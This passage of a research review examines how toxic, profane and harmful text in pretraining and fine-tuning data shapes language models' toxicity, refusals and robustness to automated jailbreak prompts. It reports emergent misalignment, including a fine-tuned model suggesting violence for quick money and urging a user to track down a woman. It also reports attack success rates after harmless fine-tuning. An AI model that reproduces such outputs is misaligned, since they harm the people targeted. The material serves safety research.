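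The experiment also gives the best evidence that C4's word list made models less toxic. Filtering with the list lowered toxic generation from 41.8% to 31.8% and removed 21.4% of the corpus, almost exactly the share that Dodge and colleagues had found. The classifier was somewhat more efficient. On a combined score that included toxic prompts and prompts about social groups, the list reduced toxic generation by 25.6%, while the classifier with a threshold of 0.7 reduced it by 23.8% and removed only 14.2% of the corpus.

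Quality filters had a different effect. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Filtering at each of the four thresholds improved question answering but raised toxic generation from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%. Removing the text the classifier scored highest also raised toxic generation, to 44.3%, so the quality score doesn't explain the increase well, and some of the increase may be chance. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a quality classifier, such as one trained on Reddit votes, will also remove toxicity.

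### Adding 4chan posts to the corpus

Most people use a model only after post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining could make post-training work better.

They trained models with about a billion weights, using the Olmo-1B design, on C4 mixed with posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racist abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, at about 20 billion tokens, and the 4chan posts were added to it. The researchers trained two models at each share to reduce the effect of chance.

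#### Why more toxic text could help

While a neural network processes a text, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

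E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is a direction of length 1, so the entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, politics, pushing a model away from toxicity also disrupts what it writes about politics.

The researchers tested this idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. The lowest possible average entanglement was 0.43, but in practice it was about 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell sharply as the network saw more examples of it. C4 contains little toxic text, so a model trained on it may also represent toxicity with high entanglement.

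To check this in the larger models, they trained probes, simple classifiers meant to tell toxic texts from harmless ones using only the model's activations. They fitted one to each of the model's 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a text. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in models trained on 25% 4chan text than in models trained on none. The gain was larger among the most accurate heads, which are the only ones used in steering.

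#### Steering the models

The researchers then reduced toxicity with inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. They picked 30 attention heads and shifted the heads' activations away from the toxic direction at each generated token, trying three strengths of shift.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose corpus was 10% 4chan. Perspective scored toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen's prompts are about minority groups. The last column measures each model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so lower is better there too.

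| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

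Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results. When both models were weakly steered, the 4chan model became much less toxic than the C4 model and predicted text almost as well as before.

At higher steering strengths, the advantage of adding 4chan data depends on the test. Steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more, so the fairest comparison is between versions with a similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, which covers abuse of minorities (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, which covers general toxic prompts (14.3 against 13.3). On that second test, adding 4chan data therefore helped only with light steering.

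The benefit of steering grew until 4chan made up 10% of the corpus. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, but remained less toxic than the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues call 10% the best share only for models and corpora of this size, and say developers would have to find the best share for their own.

With ordinary post-training, the benefit of adding 4chan text to the pretraining data depended on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies, adding 10% 4chan text lowered the ToxiGen toxicity score only from 39.3 to 37.6. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, it lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5 on ToxiGen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. The gains with DPO levelled off at 10% to 15% 4chan text, and toxicity rose again at 20%.

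The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to make them produce harmful content. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. They used only 200 prompts, so the difference between the two models with strong steering could be due to chance.

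This approach would be riskier for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone running the model could leave out the steering and get the version that scores 46 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree with Li and colleagues that deletion alone is a poor approach, but they don't conclude that a model should train on raw abuse. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using a language model and a smaller classifier and taking the higher of the two scores. They then tried several alternatives to deletion:

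- **Rewriting:** A language model rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 to explain its context and dangers. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- **Refusals:** The worst text, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons.
- **Moral education:** A language model turned these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
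- **Warning markers:** The researchers inserted a special marker at 5% of the positions in harmful passages. When the trained model wrote, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

All the models then went through post-training that included refusing harmful requests, after which they complied with almost none. But after further training on school mathematics, which had nothing to do with safety, the models differed widely in how often they complied. The attack success rate in the next table is the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after the mathematics training.

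| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | About 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but the model also had less text to learn from, on fewer subjects, which could have weakened it in other ways. The five-point rise is smaller than the improvement from each of the last three additions except moral education, so there is stronger evidence that the additions helped.

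When the researchers introduced the markers only in post-training, the success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as when they used them from the start.

These methods could make a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The researchers tested 300 such requests and found no increase in refusals, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. The methods also require a lot of computation, since the rewritten text alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

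### Filtering, rewriting and labelling in 2026

The most impressive recent result for deletion comes from removing knowledge rather than abuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models as a stand-in for knowledge that a developer might consider dangerous. Filtering individual tokens removed as much medical ability as deleting whole documents, and did less damage to other abilities.

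The method worked better as models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on filtered text would need about 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine as well as one trained on unfiltered text. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered models to behave appropriately when asked about medicine. This is evidence that developers can teach a model to handle requests about a subject without the model first learning that subject in detail.

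Filtering by token would suit Urban Dictionary better than C4's rule, but like a blocklist it could miss insults made up of ordinary words.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a more targeted form of rewriting than Maini and colleagues used. A language model finds the toxic parts of a text and replaces them, keeping the meaning of the rest. Training GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on the rewritten text reduced its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. Gehman and colleagues got a similar reduction in a smaller GPT-2 by training it further on the least toxic documents. Rewriting may therefore not reduce toxicity much more than careful selection, but it keeps information that selection would discard. It suits dictionaries poorly, though, because an entry that defines a slur is useless if the slur is replaced.

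A third option is to keep toxic text and label it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the advantage with a model that has to guess whether a text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. Its prediction of the next word averages over the possible sources:

p(word | context) = Σ p(word | context, source) × p(source | context)

Suppose a prompt contains insults, and the model gives it an 80% chance of coming from an abusive forum. If half the replies on the forum are abusive, compared with 2% elsewhere, the chance of an abusive reply is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 40%. If a label marks the next passage as coming from elsewhere, the chance is 2%, whatever the prompt contains. These numbers are invented, but they show why a user who controls the context can control the model's style without such a label.

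In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained models with two labels, for good and bad text. Castillo and colleagues later used 844, each describing a feature of the next passage, such as its subject or style. A separate part of the model reads the labels, and the text cannot change them. The researchers also joined passages from different documents, so that the model had to use the labels instead of relying on the earlier text. Their model, with 3 billion weights, responded more strongly to steering than comparable models and resisted prompts designed to override the steering.

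Li and colleagues tested simpler labels as a comparison for their own method. They marked each post in the corpus as toxic or non-toxic, then asked the model for a non-toxic one. This lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 19.0, but toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was still 30.1, almost as high as for the untreated clean model.

Developers can also add good examples without cleaning the rest of the corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added machine-written text to the usual mixture to influence how models behave, and argues that the whole mixture may not need special filtering. The timing of such additions can matter as well as the amount. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or text about safety. Later training with DPO made both kinds of model refuse fewer harmful requests, but the drop was smaller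 for those that had finished on safety text. Their refusals fell by 7.2 percentage points on AdvBench, compared with 11.8 for the web-text models, and by 35.7 points on the unsafe requests in XSTest, compared with 51.2.

Filtering nonetheless remains normal practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing harmful and sexual content before pretraining and adding safety training afterwards.

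BabyLM is a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Its corpus includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used Detoxify to label the corpus's sentences and found 3.12% of them toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of the corpus used to train Google's BERT. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), models trained on the old BabyLM corpus sometimes produced hate speech, so the organisers released a detoxified version.

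### Why the results differ

Longpre and colleagues found that a model trained on more toxic text writes more of it and recognises it better. Li and colleagues found the same before they steered their models. Li and colleagues reached a different main conclusion because they measured toxicity after steering, which depends on the model recognising toxic text.

How well deletion works also depends on the type of harm. It works well on knowledge such as medicine, which comes from particular texts, because a model that never trains on those texts learns little of it. It works moderately well on abusive language, which mostly uses ordinary words and grammar, so a model can still put an insult together from harmless material. It works badly as a way of teaching refusal, because a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can turn it down.

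Later training can hide or reverse the effects of the corpus. Maini and colleagues' models looked equally safe after post-training, and the difference between them appeared only after the mathematics training. An experiment that stopped earlier would have found that pretraining text had no effect on refusals. DPO benefited from 4chan text in Li and colleagues' experiment but weakened refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. It trains a model towards the replies its developers prefer, which may not be the safest.

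These results are hard to apply to the largest models because the main experiments used models with between 1 and 3 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, while Mohri and colleagues found that larger models, if trained for long enough, predicted text better without filters. These findings can both be true because the first study measured how well filters remove a particular ability and the second measured general performance.

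The 10% figure for 4chan is especially hard to scale up. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so their experiment doesn't show whether the share or the total amount of toxic text matters. The 10% model trained on about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. A corpus of 6.35 trillion tokens, the size of Dolma 3 Mix, would contain 127 billion toxic tokens if only 2% of it were toxic. If the total amount matters, large models already train on far more toxic text than they need, and adding 4chan would achieve nothing.

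### Training a model to swear

Toxicity filters remove swearing along with abuse, so it is useful to know whether swearing does harm by itself. Research on emergent misalignment gives reason to suspect that it might. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that such training strengthens a bad character, or persona, that the model had already learned to imitate.

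*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to test coarse language alone. The researcher asked a model to explain topics taken from Wikipedia article titles. Another model, instructed to keep the facts and helpful advice, rewrote the answers with frequent swearing. Two models then checked that each rewritten answer was not hostile, speculative or derogatory, and about 2,000 passed.

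The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the profane answers and another on the polite originals. Both then answered the general prompts from Betley and colleagues' experiment, including "hey I feel bored" and an offer to grant one wish.

The automatic judge was biased against swearing. It gave 10 out of 100 for alignment with human values to a cheerful, profane description of the Svalbard seed vault, which stores seeds of the world's crops. The researcher switched to another judge and told it to ignore tone, but some bias remained. A developer relying on such a judge could easily mistake a model that swears for a dangerous one.

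The researcher therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and another 2 were merely selfish. The model trained on polite answers had produced no malicious ones. One of the 75 answers told a bored user to be more specific and insulted them, which is harmless. Another wished for an FBI file on the rock band The Doors. A much more disturbing one asked the user to track down a woman it described in degrading terms.

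Coarse language therefore changed the model's behaviour in other respects, but less than the automatic scores indicated. The researcher concluded that the model had taken on the character of someone who swears a lot, unlike the "cartoonishly evil" character in other experiments. The 10 malicious answers came from the worst-rated part of the model's output, so 13% is not the rate for the model as a whole. One person made nearly all the judgments, and helpers checked 10 of them.

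It is also unclear whether swearing alone caused the change. The researcher checked only 30 of the final training examples by hand, and the rewriting could have made the answers gruffer as well as coarser. The profane model was also less coherent, so some odd answers may have been mistakes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by measuring a model's abilities and coherence alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, with abusive and dangerous content as separate categories. Across eight models and 13 sets of training data, they found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways. They also mention earlier work in which training on crude but harmless answers about excrement caused misalignment.

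Results from one model may not apply to others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among those with more than 200 billion weights, so an experiment on an 8-billion-weight model is weak evidence about the largest ones. The damage may also be easy to repair. In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The LessWrong post proposes trying this on the profane model but doesn't report a result.

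Fine-tuning on 2,000 answers full of swearing is also very different from pretraining on a corpus with some swearing in it. A model learns to swear all the time if every example in the last stage of training is profane, whereas in pretraining it learns where people swear and where they don't.

### What models know about slang

Toxicity filters remove some slang, which Urban Dictionary was supposed to supply to Watson. In *Urban Dictionary Embeddings for Slang NLP Applications*, Wilson, Magdy and colleagues (2020) tested what a program could learn from the dictionary alone. They copied the whole site in October 2019, when it had about 2 million terms with an average of 1.8 definitions each, and used every entry regardless of its votes.

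They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. To test embeddings, researchers compare the similarity of two words' lists with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The table gives the correlations between the two for embeddings trained on Urban Dictionary's 200 million tokens and for a standard set trained on 600 billion tokens of web text. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

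| Words in the test | Urban Dictionary | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 0.876 | 0.790 |
| Labels for images | 0.809 | 0.755 |
| Nouns | 0.739 | 0.652 |
| Terms from the news | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Rare words | 0.387 | 0.553 |

Embeddings trained on Urban Dictionary did better on everyday words with one three-thousandth of the text, but worse on news terms and rare words. The dictionary's jokes and abuse evidently did not stop a program from learning what common words mean. One reason may be that a dictionary puts a word next to its explanation, so each token is more informative than in ordinary text. *FeelsGoodMan* (2021) reports that the embeddings also gave slightly better results than others at recognising sentiment (64.4% accuracy) and sarcasm (80.2%). None of these tests measures whether the embeddings also learned to associate women or minorities with the insults in their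 definitions.

Other researchers have been more selective. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022) attributed Urban Dictionary's "noisy and opinionated entries" to its voting system and low bar for new entries, and used only the example sentences. *Slangvolution* (2022), a study of how slang changes, started with 3,534,966 definitions, reduced them to 488,010 entries and trained a model on a random 100,000 of those.

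Large language models learn a good deal of slang without special training. *Toward Informal Language Processing* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses film subtitles to test how well models detect slang and identify its region or period of origin. GPT-4 did well without any examples. Much smaller models, similar to BERT, did about as well after training on the researchers' data. A small amount of suitable text can therefore make up for a lack of general knowledge about slang, at least for these tasks.

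Models seem to have a poorer command of insults than people do. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) altered the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. The models kept using the same few insults. Other models trained on this text to rewrite toxic sentences politely did up to 30% worse than those trained on insults written by people. The narrow vocabulary could come from filtered corpora or from post-training that discourages abuse, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, developers who delete the public's insults can't fully replace them with machine-written ones when training a detoxification tool.

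No published experiment appears to have trained matched language models with and without Urban Dictionary. Adding it would probably have little effect on a large model's general behaviour. The 200 million tokens that Wilson and colleagues collected would make up about 0.003% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix, far below the share of toxic text in any of these experiments. The effect on individual words could be much larger. If a new slang term appears almost nowhere else, a model may learn its meaning mainly from the dictionary, and an abusive definition would then make up a large part of the model's training text about the word.
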